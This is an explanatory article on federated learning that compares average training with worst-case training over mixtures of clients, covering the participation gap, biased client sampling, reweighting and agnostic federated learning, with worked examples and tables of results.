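# How models trained on a population of users perform on new users: worst-case guarantees over mixtures

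## How a new user's data can differ from the training mixture

A machine-learning model is usually trained on data from one group of people and then used by another. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word learns from some phone owners' typing and is then used by many more, and a hospital may install a tumour detector trained on other hospitals' slides. Textbook learning theory assumes that the examples a model meets in use come from the same probability distribution as its training examples. This assumption often fails for a new user, who contributed no training data, because people write, take photographs and fall ill in different ways. One way to limit how badly the model can do on a new user is to assume that their data is a mixture of the training users' data and minimise the loss on the worst such mixture.

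Much of this work comes from federated learning, which trains one shared model while the raw data stay with their holders. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and called the participating phones "clients", which a central server coordinates. A client can be any single source of training data, such as a phone user, a hospital or a person who writes product reviews. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, put the typical number of clients at 2 to 100 when they are organisations, and at up to ten billion when they are phones and other devices. At the small end, Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, linked one site in the United Kingdom and one in Thailand to fine-tune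 a chest X-ray classifier on synthetic data.

### Clients, losses and average training

Each client $i$ has a client distribution $q_i$, the probability distribution that generates its examples. For a keyboard, an example might be a few typed words together with the word that followed. A model is a long list of parameters, $w$, and a loss function $f(w;\xi)$ gives a number for each example $\xi$, small when the model predicts well. The loss of the model on client $i$ is the expected value

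$$F_i(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q_i}\,[f(w;\xi)].$$

This covers everything the client might produce, including examples it has not produced yet, so an engineer can only estimate it from a finite sample.

Average training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in the literature, looks for the $w$ that minimises the mean loss over the $n$ training clients, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i F_i(w)$. This is also the loss on the training mixture $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i$, the distribution you get by picking a client at random and then an example from that client. McMahan and colleagues instead weight each client by its number of examples, so a heavy typist counts for more than a light one. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) weights all clients equally, as do the examples below.

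The standard algorithm for average training is federated averaging, or FedAvg, introduced by McMahan and colleagues. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) still places it and its variants among the most popular in practice. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to a random set of available clients. Each client takes several steps of gradient descent on its own data, adjusting the parameters to lower its own loss, and returns the result. The server averages the returned parameters and starts the next round from that average. A phone model typically needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, by Avent and colleagues' estimate. Taking several local steps reduces communication, which is the scarce resource on phones, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds that way. With a single local step and every client taking part, FedAvg is ordinary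 gradient descent on the average loss. It therefore offers no special protection to a client whose loss is far above the average.

### Changed proportions, blends and strangers

The mix of users a model serves can differ from the mix it was trained on. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) gives an example in which the training data come mostly from expensive phones, whose owners are 70% technical people and 30% everybody else. Among owners of cheaper phones, which are the majority worldwide, the split is 5% to 95%. Both kinds of user appear in the training data, but technical people are overrepresented.

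Training on phones usually represents users in the wrong proportions. A phone usually joins in only while it is charging, idle and on free wi-fi, which tends to be at night, so the hour of training affects which longitudes are represented, as Avent and colleagues point out. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days of training one Japanese-language model for Google's keyboard. Of these, 8.5 million (23.9%) contributed, 20.5 million never received a task from the server, and 6.5 million received at least one task but never finished one. Phones that were available more often were more likely to be selected. Google's newer system first collects encrypted data and then trains on secure servers, and for the same kind of model it used all 17.8 million uploads evenly. This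 removes the advantage of phones that are charged often, but it still leaves out people whose phones held no eligible data, who were the vast majority of those still missing.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call a change of proportions a subpopulation shift. Their benchmark, *WILDS*, has ten datasets with natural shifts, which are differences between training and deployment data that arise from real people, places or devices rather than an experimenter's design. On its satellite images, a land-use classifier reaches 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. Its overall accuracy therefore changes with the share of African images, even if the images from each region stay the same.

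A new user can also be a blend of known clients. Imagine a phone owner whose work e-mail reads like client 1's and whose messages to friends read like client 2's. If 70% of this person's typing is work e-mail, each new example comes from $q_1$ with probability 0.7 and from $q_2$ with probability 0.3. In general, a mixture of clients is a distribution

$$p_\pi=\sum_{i=1}^n \pi_i q_i,$$

where the weights $\pi_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2020), in *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, assume that the devices absent from training have this form. Their ground is that if the training devices are a representative sample of the population, some mixture of them will approximate any device well. The assumption is older than federated learning: *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) traces the problem of predicting well on an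 arbitrary mixture of known sources to work by Mansour and colleagues in 2008.

Changed proportions and blended users lead to the same formula, so a guarantee over mixtures covers both. It is hard to object to $p_\pi$ as a description of a whole population's traffic after its proportions change. Using $p_\pi$ to describe one blended user's data is much more contentious, because real people's data may not look like that.

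A new user may also resemble no client and no blend of clients. For example, a hospital might buy a type of scanner that no training hospital owned, and its images might have a tint that appears nowhere in the training data. No choice of $\pi$ reproduces this, since the formula can only redistribute weight among existing sources. The nearest standard term is domain generalisation, which Koh and colleagues use when the training and test sources do not overlap, as when a tumour model is trained on data from some hospitals and tested on data from another. The term fits only loosely, because a hospital absent from training may still have patients and equipment that amount to a blend of the others', and a source present in training may be so rare that it might as well be missing.

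In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) show how to measure the total effect of these differences without determining which kind caused it. They treat every client, seen or unseen, as a draw from one large population. An unseen user contributes no training data but receives the finished model. The participation gap is the expected loss on unseen users minus the expected loss on fresh data from clients that took part in training. To estimate it, an experimenter holds out all the data from some clients, say 20% of them, and part of the data from every remaining client. Comparing the losses on these two held-out sets separates the effect of a new user from the out-of-sample gap, which is Yuan and colleagues' term for the effect of new examples from a known user.

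They found significant participation gaps in all six of their tasks, four in image classification and two in text prediction. Later work has given the gap uneven attention. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) observes that most theoretical studies of federated learning deal with the out-of-sample gap, and *FedUDG* (November 2026) finds that methods for handling differences between clients are still generally tested only on distributions represented in training.

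### Different inputs and different labelling rules

Cutting across all this is a distinction about what differs. In most of these tasks an example is a pair, an input $x$ and a correct output $y$, and a client distribution factors into two parts:

$$q_i(x,y)=q_i(x)\,q_i(y\mid x).$$

Here $q_i(x)$ is the distribution of inputs the client produces, and $q_i(y\mid x)$ is the client's labelling rule, which describes how the correct output depends on the input.

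Two people's inputs differ if they write the same letters with a different slant or stroke width. The shape on the page still determines the letter, at least when the writing is legible, so a single model that has learned which shapes correspond to which letters can serve both people. Avent and colleagues describe the problem in this case as "at least in principle well specified". A model of limited size, or one that has seen few left-slanting letters, may still do badly on them.

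Yuan and colleagues demonstrated that differences of this sort matter. Experimenters often create artificial clients by dividing a pooled dataset so that each client has its own proportions of the labels. One client might get many sevens, for example, and another many threes. When Yuan and colleagues did this with a collection of handwritten digits, the label proportions were more uneven than among the real writers, but there was no significant participation gap. There was a clear gap when they grouped the same kind of data by actual writer. New writers were evidently hard for the model because of their handwriting, not their mix of digits.

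Labelling rules differ when the same input has different correct outputs for different people. For example, two reviewers might both write "it does the job" when one means three stars and the other means five. A model that sees only the text must give both the same prediction, so it will be wrong about at least one of them, however much data it has. Avent and colleagues say this kind of personal and regional variation occurs in sentiment and next-word prediction, and suggest that some form of personalisation may then be essential.

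Changing only the proportions of users can also change the labelling rule of the pooled data. Suppose the two reviewers write "it does the job" equally often and have equal weight in training. The phrase then goes with five stars half the time in the training mixture. If 90% of the deployed population is like the generous reviewer, it goes with five stars 90% of the time. The best single prediction therefore changes, even though neither reviewer's habits have. This cannot happen when all clients share one labelling rule, because every mixture of them has that rule too.

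### The worst mixture is the worst client

Worst-case guarantees over mixtures rest on a short piece of algebra. Fix a model $w$. Its loss on a mixture is an expectation over $p_\pi$, and an expectation over a weighted sum of distributions is the weighted sum of the expectations:

$$F(w;p_\pi)=\int f(w;\xi)\sum_{i=1}^n\pi_i\,dq_i(\xi)=\sum_{i=1}^n\pi_i\int f(w;\xi)\,dq_i(\xi)=\sum_{i=1}^n\pi_i F_i(w).$$

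So the loss on a blended user is the same blend of the clients' losses. Since the weights add up to one, this blend can never exceed the largest $F_i(w)$, and it reaches that value when all the weight sits on the client with the largest loss. Hence

$$\max_{\pi}\,F(w;p_\pi)=\max_{i}\,F_i(w),$$

where the maximum on the left runs over all possible mixtures. There are infinitely many mixtures, and $n$ numbers are enough to bound the loss on every one of them.

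A performance guarantee for every client in the training set also covers every mixture of those clients, because no mixture is harder for the model than the hardest client. This reasoning requires a performance measure that averages over single examples, such as a loss or an error rate. It fails for AUROC, which Garcia-Dias and colleagues report for their X-ray models. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A model can rank patients perfectly within each of two hospitals and still rank the pooled patients badly if its scores run higher at one hospital.

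A small example makes the quantities concrete. Three equally weighted clients have losses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 under some model. The average loss, which is what average training looks at, is $(0.1+0.2+0.6)/3=0.3$. A new user whose data blend the three with weights $(0.2,\,0.2,\,0.6)$ suffers

$$0.2\times0.1+0.2\times0.2+0.6\times0.6=0.42.$$

The worst mixture puts all its weight on client 3 and has a loss of 0.6. If a new user's data is not a mixture of the three clients' data, these numbers don't bound the loss, which could be 0.9 or 0.05.

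Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.4 on each of the three clients. Average training selects the first model, because its average loss is 0.3 and the second's is 0.4. Worst-case training, also called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), minimises the largest loss over a chosen set of mixtures, called the mixture set. If that set contains all mixtures, DRO selects the second model, because its largest loss is 0.4 and the first's is 0.6. The blended user is slightly better off with the second model (0.4 against 0.42), but clients 1 and 2 are much worse off.

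Researchers disagree about how to serve new users whose data differs from the training mixture. Some would keep average training and recruit more users, so that the training mixture comes closer to the population it serves. Others minimise the worst loss over all mixtures of training clients, or only over moderate mixtures, in which no single client can take all the weight. A third group adapts the model to each user instead of using one model for everybody. For instance, *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) uses a compact profile of an unseen client's unlabelled data to choose a model for that client. The choice between these approaches depends on questions still in dispute: whether real users are mixtures of training clients at all, whether a low worst-case loss in training carries over to fresh data, how well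 worst-case training handles natural shifts between reviewers, hospitals and regions, and how much it worsens results for users who were already well served.

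## The case for minimising average loss over many users

The case for continuing to minimise average loss while recruiting more users depends on training users and later users belonging to the same large population, with training users drawn from it at random. If so, the training mixture approaches the population average as more users join, and a model that does well on the training mixture should also do well on the population average.

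### A population of clients

Charles and Konečný (2020), in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*, set out this model with phones in mind. Google had trained a next-word model for its keyboard in 3,000 rounds with up to 500 phones in each. At most 1.5 million phones took part, and the app had over a billion installs. With so small a share of users in training, low loss on a fixed list of clients is an odd goal. Charles and Konečný instead treat each client $c$ as a draw from a distribution $\mathcal P$ over all possible clients, and each example as a draw from that client's own distribution $q_c$. The loss to minimise then has two levels:

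$$F_{\text{pop}}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal P}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q_c}[f(w;\xi)]\,\Big].$$

The inner expectation is one person's average loss, and the outer one averages that loss over people. Yuan and colleagues use the same expression with an optional weight for each client.

If an engineer fixes a model before looking at any data, its losses on $n$ randomly chosen clients are independent draws, and their mean typically differs from $F_{\text{pop}}$ by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss between clients. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, the difference is about 0.02 with 100 clients and 0.002 with 10,000. This calculation doesn't hold in real training, because the engineer chooses the model by its performance on those same $n$ clients, and a large model can fit their peculiarities.

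The total shortfall splits into two parts. Write $\hat F_{\text{train}}$ for the average loss on the training examples themselves. Then

$$F_{\text{pop}}-\hat F_{\text{train}}=\underbrace{\Big(F_{\text{pop}}-\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i F_i\Big)}_{\text{participation gap}}+\underbrace{\Big(\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i F_i-\hat F_{\text{train}}\Big)}_{\text{out-of-sample gap}}.$$

The out-of-sample gap measures how much worse a model does on new examples from the clients it was trained on, and the participation gap measures how much worse it does again on new clients. If all clients had the same data distribution, the participation gap would be zero for every model.

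### Measuring the gap with a three-way split

Yuan and colleagues estimate both gaps by splitting the data twice. For example, with 100 handwritten digits from each of 1,000 writers, an experimenter could set aside 200 writers, then set aside 20 digits from each of the other 800 and train on the remaining 80. This gives 64,000 training digits, 16,000 fresh digits from the same writers, and 20,000 digits from unseen writers. The difference in loss between the first two sets estimates the out-of-sample gap, and the difference between the last two estimates the participation gap. The experimenter needs both splits because setting aside only writers wouldn't separate the two gaps, and setting aside only digits would leave no unseen writers to test on.

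The table gives their accuracies under federated training, in per cent. The last column is the drop from known to unseen clients, in percentage points.

| Task | Clients | Training examples | Fresh examples, known clients | Unseen clients | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-10 (digits) | writers | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 |
| EMNIST-62 (digits and letters) | writers | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 |
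| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | artificial | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | artificial | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 |
| Shakespeare (next character) | roles in the plays | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 |
| StackOverflow (next word) | website users | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 |

These numbers are encouraging for anyone who wants to keep average training. The out-of-sample gap is larger than the participation gap in five of the six tasks, and on CIFAR-100 it is 42.6 points against 3.0. The two largest participation gaps come from clients that Yuan and colleagues constructed. The roles in the Shakespeare task are hardly separate users either, since one man wrote most of their lines. In the remaining three tasks, where the clients are real people, the participation gap is below one point.

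However, a small drop in accuracy can be a large relative rise in errors. On digits, the error rate is 0.4% for known writers and 1.1% for unseen ones, nearly three times as high. The gap is not specific to federated algorithms. When Yuan and colleagues pooled all the training data on one machine and trained in the ordinary way, the gap remained in every task and grew to 4.3 points on CIFAR-100.

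### More people or more data

If the population model is right, training on more clients should shrink the participation gap. Yuan and colleagues trained on random subsets of clients, varying the number of clients in each. As that number grew, accuracy on unseen clients rose steadily and the gap tended to shrink. But each extra client also added data, and more data would help even without more clients.

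A second test on the digits held the total amount of data fixed. At one extreme, 5% of the writers took part and gave 128 examples each. At the other, 80% took part and gave 8 each. The model did better when the same total came from more writers, both on unseen writers and on new digits from writers it had trained on.

Survey statisticians have long known that correlated answers from the same cluster add less information than independent ones. In 1965 Leslie Kish introduced the design effect, which measures this loss. For equal clusters of $m$ answers whose correlation within a cluster is $r$, the effective sample size is the actual size divided by $1+(m-1)r$. If $r$ is 0.1 and there are 6,400 digits in total, 50 writers with 128 digits each provide as much information as about 470 independent digits, while 800 writers with 8 each provide as much as about 3,760. Kish's formula applies to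 estimating an average, and training a network is more complicated, but the experiment also favoured more writers with fewer digits each.

### Why artificial clients can hide the gap

The artificial clients that showed almost no participation gap on handwritten digits came from label-based partitioning, in which the experimenter draws each client's quota of examples for each label from a common pool.

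The gap is missing because every client's loss is a weighted average of the same ten per-label losses. Let $L_y(w)$ be the model's expected loss on pool images with label $y$, and let client $c$ have a share $s_c(y)$ of that label. The client's loss is then $\sum_y s_c(y)\,L_y(w)$. The values $L_0,\dots,L_9$ are the same for known and unseen clients because all clients' images come from the same pool. Only a difference in average label shares can create a gap, and such differences soon even out over many clients. When each client is a real writer, the loss on a seven depends on who wrote it, and the training set contains other sevens by the known writers but none by the unseen ones.

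Yuan and colleagues make the same point using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A label-based client covers the full variety of each digit, so a modest number of such clients covers the population, whereas a real writer covers only a small part of it. To check this, they estimated the average entropy of a client's data. The main text gives 48 nats (a unit of entropy) for label-based clients and 44 for real writers, while an appendix gives 50 and 40, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

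For datasets without users, they propose semantic partitioning. A network already trained on other images turns each picture into a list of numbers that reflects its content. An algorithm then sorts the pictures within each label into one cluster per client, and matches clusters across labels so that each client receives groups of pictures that resemble one another. On handwriting, this gives a client a consistent style across all ten digits. On both CIFAR datasets, semantic partitioning produced a participation gap that label-based partitioning had not produced.

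This approximates real users better than random label shares do, but the clustering algorithm determines how different the clients are. The 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 therefore show that a gap of that size is possible, but we can learn little from them about how much real photographers differ.

### What the theory adds

Experiments measure the gap for one model and one group of clients. The theoretical work asks what keeps it small in general. *Generalization in Federated Learning*, whose authors are Wang, Long and Mao, answers with a thought experiment. Imagine that the clients come in $n$ pairs, and that a coin flip decides which member of each pair takes part in training. Further coin flips decide which of each client's examples go into training and which stay out. Call the first set of flips $V$, the second $U$, the finished model $W$, and the full collection of candidate examples $\tilde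 Z$. If each participant trains on $m$ examples and losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected total shortfall is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W;V\mid\tilde Z,U)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W;U\mid\tilde Z,V)}{nm}}.$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much an observer who already has all the candidate examples could learn about the coin flips from the finished model. The first term bounds the participation gap. If nobody could tell from the model who had taken part, that term would be zero, and participants would have no advantage over anyone else.

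If the model reveals 5 nats about who took part, the first term is 0.1 with 1,000 clients and 0.01 with 100,000. The number of examples per client, $m$, appears only in the second term, which agrees with the test at fixed total data. If the model instead reveals every flip, it reveals 0.69 nats per pair, and the first term stays at about 1.18 however many clients join. The bound is then useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. On this account, more clients help only if the information the model reveals about who took part grows more slowly than the number of clients.

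Differential privacy guarantees that the trained model would be nearly the same without any one person's data. This limits how much the model can reveal about who took part, so it also limits the participation gap. When Wang, Long and Mao tested versions of their bounds on digits and photographs, the values were close to the measured shortfall. But they created their clients by sorting images by label, so it is unclear how tight the bounds are for real users.

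Real populations also have more than two levels. For example, phones belong to people, who live in regions and speak languages. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of levels. Its bound implies the 2025 bound for bounded losses, and depends on how far the distribution of possible trained models shifts when one region, client or example is swapped for another. The top levels matter most, because one region affects every client inside it.

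The error can be calculated exactly for a toy problem in which the "model" is just the average of all the data. To a close approximation, each level adds to the error in proportion to its variance divided by the number of units sampled at that level. With five countries, 1,000 phones in each, 100 messages on each phone and equal variance at every level, the countries contribute 1,000 times as much error as the phones. Adding a sixth country would therefore reduce the error much more than doubling the number of phones in the original five, which would barely change it.

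"More users" therefore has to mean more varied users. In *Advocating for the Silent*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue that many clients are redundant, like drones that survey overlapping territory, and that a small share of clients provides most of what a model can apply to clients that never take part in training. Their method chooses and weights clients to cover more varied data, and they report better results than standard methods on three datasets.

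### Averages and the people in the tail

A model can have a participation gap of zero and still serve some users badly. Recruiting more users makes the estimate of the mean loss more accurate, but training still minimises the mean. If the model with the lowest mean loss has a high loss on 5% of the population, training on an unlimited number of users will produce that same model.

Yuan and colleagues' own results have such a tail. On EMNIST-62, average accuracy for unseen writers is 85.4%, but the writer at the 5th percentile gets 64.7%. On the digits, the median writer gets a perfect score whether known or unseen, while at the 5th percentile known writers still score 100% and unseen ones 91.7%. This is the best evidence that being new lowers accuracy more in the tail than on average, but the measure is coarse, since a single mistake in twelve digits gives 91.7%. Elsewhere, known clients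 have most of the same tail. At the 5th percentile they score 66.7% on EMNIST-62, only two points more than unseen writers, so low accuracy in the tail depends mostly on who the user is and much less on whether that user took part in training.

The same data give defenders of averaging a partial reply. Training on pooled data gave unseen clients a higher average accuracy than federated training in five of the six tasks, and in all five the 5th percentile rose by more than the average did. On EMNIST-62, the average rose by 0.7 points and the 5th percentile by 5.9. Improving the average can evidently help the clients with the lowest accuracy too. But the percentiles are noisy, especially on CIFAR-100, where only 20 clients were unseen and the 5th percentile is close to the worst client's accuracy. The objective also doesn't guarantee that the next improvement will help these clients. Yuan and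 colleagues recommend reporting the spread of results across clients as well as the mean, which would at least show when some clients do badly despite a good average.

### Who gets to train

The second objection is to the assumption of random sampling. According to Charles and Konečný, phones check in for training when they meet the eligibility rules, and the server has little control over which ones do. $\mathcal P$ is then a distribution over the phones that check in, which may differ from the population that will use the model, as in Mohri and colleagues' example of expensive and cheap phones. Engineers also evaluate the model on phones that are eligible at the time. A three-way split of the phones that check in would still miss people whose phones never qualify, because they are in neither the known group nor the unseen one.

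Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *Applied Federated Learning*, saw the effect of availability while training a model that decides when Google's keyboard should offer a search suggestion. They used only phones with at least 2 GB of memory that were set to US or Canadian English. Most training took place at night in North America. During the North American day, the available phones included many in and around India, where US English is a common default, and perhaps older phones whose batteries needed a daytime charge. The model's loss on the phones available for evaluation was highest during the day, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the skewed daytime population. A later version of the system fixed the language filter.

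*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system, acknowledges that its rules on charging, memory and unmetered networks may bias which users' phones take part in training, since in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered network. Before release, engineers compare the new model with the old one in live experiments on users, which should expose an inferior model whatever the cause. The paper reports no problem so far, but calls this "likely application and population dependent". Live experiments help because they can include people whose phones never train. But they also usually report averages. If 95% of users gain one point of accuracy and 5% lose four, the experiment shows an average gain of 0.75 points.

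Correcting the weights is a more principled remedy. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) distinguishes enrolment, which determines whether a phone can ever train, from participation, which determines whether it trains in a given round. Suppose new phones enrol with probability 0.5 and old ones with probability 0.1, and any enrolled phone joins a round with probability 0.2. A new phone then has a 0.1 chance of being included in a round, and an old one has a 0.02 chance. If the server weights each update by the inverse of that chance, updates from new phones get a weight of 10 and those from old phones get 50, and the expected update matches that of the whole population.

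This works only if every relevant type of client has some chance of inclusion and the recorded facts about clients account for any link between inclusion and the updates they send. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of a type of phone that the rules exclude altogether. The server also needs information about people who never enrolled. If it has only population totals, Morishita proposes reweighting the enrolled clients until their shares by region and device type, for example, match those totals. This removes only the part of the bias that the chosen totals explain.

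Much existing work corrects the participation filter alone. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026), for instance, studies simulated clients whose availability depends on their mix of image classes. Morishita proves that if enrolment rates differ and the server ignores them, there can be an error that further rounds will never remove. In the cases the theorem covers, this remaining error grows with the square of the error in the weights and with the diversity of the clients. In his simulations, plain averaging produced a visibly worse model for the target population, correcting participation alone closed part of the gap, and correcting both filters closed nearly all of it. The simulations used synthetic data and a simple classifier, and the benefit of matching population totals shrank as those totals became less accurate.

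This kind of reweighting keeps the same training clients but uses knowledge of the population to set new weights for them. It is a good fix only if the engineer knows who the users will be.

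## The case for guarding against every mixture of training users

Mohri and colleagues assume that nobody knows who a model's future users will be. A company that offers a model through the cloud, for instance, may have customers who never share any data with it. Any single set of proportions for mixing the training users, including the one found in the training data, is therefore a guess. They propose training for every set of proportions at once, which they call agnostic federated learning.

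### Training for unknown proportions

The objective replaces the average loss with the worst loss over a mixture set $\Lambda$:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\pi\in\Lambda}\;\sum_{i=1}^n \pi_i F_i(w).$$

If $\Lambda$ contains every mixture, the inner maximum is simply the largest client loss, which bounds the expected loss for any proportions of these clients. (The engineer only has samples of each client's data, so the full guarantee adds a generalisation bound, plus a term for users whose data are not a mixture.)

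Which mixtures this guarantee covers depends on what counts as a client. If the two clients are the expensive and cheaper phones in the example, it covers mixtures with 5% to 70% technical users, but not an app whose users are 90% technical. If the clients are technical people and everybody else, it covers every split, provided that technical people type the same way on both types of phone. This is why Mohri and colleagues use the term "domain", which can mean one client, a group of clients or a kind of data.

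They also present the objective as a form of fairness. If the domains are demographic groups, training won't improve the results for one group by raising the loss of the worst-served group. This corrects only the training procedure, so if the salaries in the data reflect discrimination against women, a model that fits every group well will reproduce it.

### Why more data does not rescue the average

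Mohri and colleagues prove that average training can do worse than worst-case training by a constant amount, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two clients who only ever produce one input, so the model has a single number to choose, the probability $p$ that it gives to label 1. For client 1 the correct label is always 1. For client 2 it is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, like a coin toss. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The expected losses are

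$$F_1(p)=-\log p,\qquad F_2(p)=-\tfrac12\log p-\tfrac12\log(1-p).$$

Average training minimises $-\tfrac34\log p-\tfrac14\log(1-p)$, because label 1 makes up three quarters of the training mixture. The minimum is at $p=\tfrac34$, where the clients' losses are

$$F_1=\log\tfrac43\approx0.288,\qquad F_2=\tfrac12\log\tfrac43+\tfrac12\log4=\log\tfrac{4}{\sqrt3}\approx0.837.$$

Worst-case training chooses $p=\tfrac12$. Both clients then have a loss of $\log2\approx0.693$, the lowest any model can achieve on client 2's coin toss. The largest loss falls from 0.837 to 0.693, a difference of $\log(2/\sqrt3)\approx0.144$. The calculation uses the clients' true distributions rather than samples, so more data would not reduce the difference.

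The example works because the two clients have different labelling rules. If they shared one rule and the model could represent it, average training with unlimited data would find that rule, and worst-case training couldn't improve on it for either client. So average training can remain at a disadvantage even with unlimited data only if the labelling rules conflict or the model is too limited to fit everyone. Improving the worst-case loss also raises client 1's loss from 0.288 to 0.693 and the average from 0.562 to 0.693. The model now gives each label probability one half, even for client 1, whose labels are perfectly predictable.

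### A game between the model and the weights

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent works when the objective is an average, because the gradient on a random example then points in the right direction on average. The maximum over clients is not an average, so Mohri and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the parameters $w$ to lower the weighted loss and the other chooses the weights $\pi$ to raise it. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the coin-toss example, the second player puts all the weight on client 2, and the first chooses $p=\tfrac12$.

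Their algorithm, Stochastic-AFL, approaches the equilibrium in small steps:

1. Start with some parameters $w$ and some weights $\pi$, for example equal ones.
2. Draw a few examples and use them to estimate how the weighted loss changes with $w$ and with $\pi$. For the weight $\pi_i$, the rate of change is simply the client's current loss, $F_i(w)$.
3. Move $w$ a short way in the direction that lowers the weighted loss, and $\pi$ a short way in the direction that raises it.
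4. If the new $\pi$ lies outside the mixture set, replace it with the nearest point inside.
5. After $T$ repetitions, output the average of all the values of $w$ along the way.

The three clients have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and start with equal weights of 0.333. With a step size of 0.5, adding half of each loss to that client's weight gives 0.383, 0.433 and 0.633, which add up to 1.45. Subtracting 0.15 from each gives the nearest valid mixture, 0.233, 0.283 and 0.483. Client 3 now has nearly half the influence on the next change to the model. Its weight keeps growing if its loss stays the highest, but if the model improves on client 3 until another client has a higher loss, weight starts to shift to that client.

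The expected gap between the output's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable worst-case loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ in the number of steps $T$, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many steps. The proof requires the loss to be convex in $w$, meaning that the loss halfway between two parameter settings is never above the average of their losses. This holds for logistic regression but not for neural networks.

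The number of steps that the bound requires can also grow with $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of clients. This is because the noise in the estimate for $\pi$ can grow in proportion to $n$ if each step checks the loss of one random client on one example. With a million clients and losses between 0 and 1, the part of the bound that concerns the weights falls to 0.1 only after about $10^{15}$ steps. The bound may well be pessimistic, but the algorithm clearly suits a few hospitals better than a population of phones.

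### Experiments on known sources

Mohri and colleagues compared worst-case training over all mixtures with average training on three tasks. The first was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with doctorate holders and everyone else as the two domains. The second was to tell shirts, pullovers and T-shirts apart in small pictures, with each garment as a domain. The third was to predict the next word, with training text from film dialogue and from the longer sentences of a standard collection of documents. They measured performance on this third task by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 80 is equivalent to guessing among 80 equally likely words.

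| Task | Hardest domain | Hardest domain: average training | Hardest domain: worst-case training | Overall: average training | Overall: worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (accuracy, %) | doctorate holders | 69.6 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 80.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (accuracy, %) | shirts | 71.2 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| Next word (perplexity) | documents | 96.98 | 86.33 | 68.18 | 79.98 |

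Worst-case training improved the hardest domain every time, but how much it hurt the other domains varied. On Fashion-MNIST there was no overall loss, with shirts gaining 3.3 points and T-shirts losing 1.3. The shirt result is noisy, with a spread of 6 to 8 points over 50 runs. In the next-word task, perplexity fell by 11% on documents and rose by 26% on conversation, from 62.50 to 78.48. Worst-case training came close on documents to a model trained only on them, which reached a perplexity of 83.97. That model is useless as a general model because its perplexity on conversation was 616.

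The trade-off is most lopsided on the income task, where only 413 of the 32,561 training examples are doctorate holders. Among 10,000 people in those proportions, worst-case training predicts correctly for about two more doctorate holders and about 200 fewer other people. Someone who expects the deployed population to resemble the census would not want this. The case for worst-case training depends on not knowing whether it will, for instance because the model might be used at a university.

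All three experiments used the same domains for training and testing, so none tested an unseen user. The income test includes new people, but they come from the same two groups, and each person is one example rather than a client with their own data. The results extend to mixtures of the tested domains, but they are not evidence about a hospital or phone owner whose data resemble none of them.

### From a few sources to many phones

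In Stochastic-AFL, the server and clients communicate at every step, which is far too often for phones. *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* (Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi, 2020) combines the same objective with the local steps of FedAvg. In each round, the server picks clients at random with probabilities given by $\pi$, so clients with higher weights train more often.

Stochastic-AFL would update the weights after every step, so they fall out of date during the local steps. To approximate the missing updates, the server picks one of the local steps at random and also collects the clients' parameters from that step. It averages these, sends the result to a second group of clients, chosen uniformly at random, and collects their losses. It then updates $\pi$ as if those losses had applied throughout the round. The total update is correct on average, but it is noisy and requires a second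 exchange per round.

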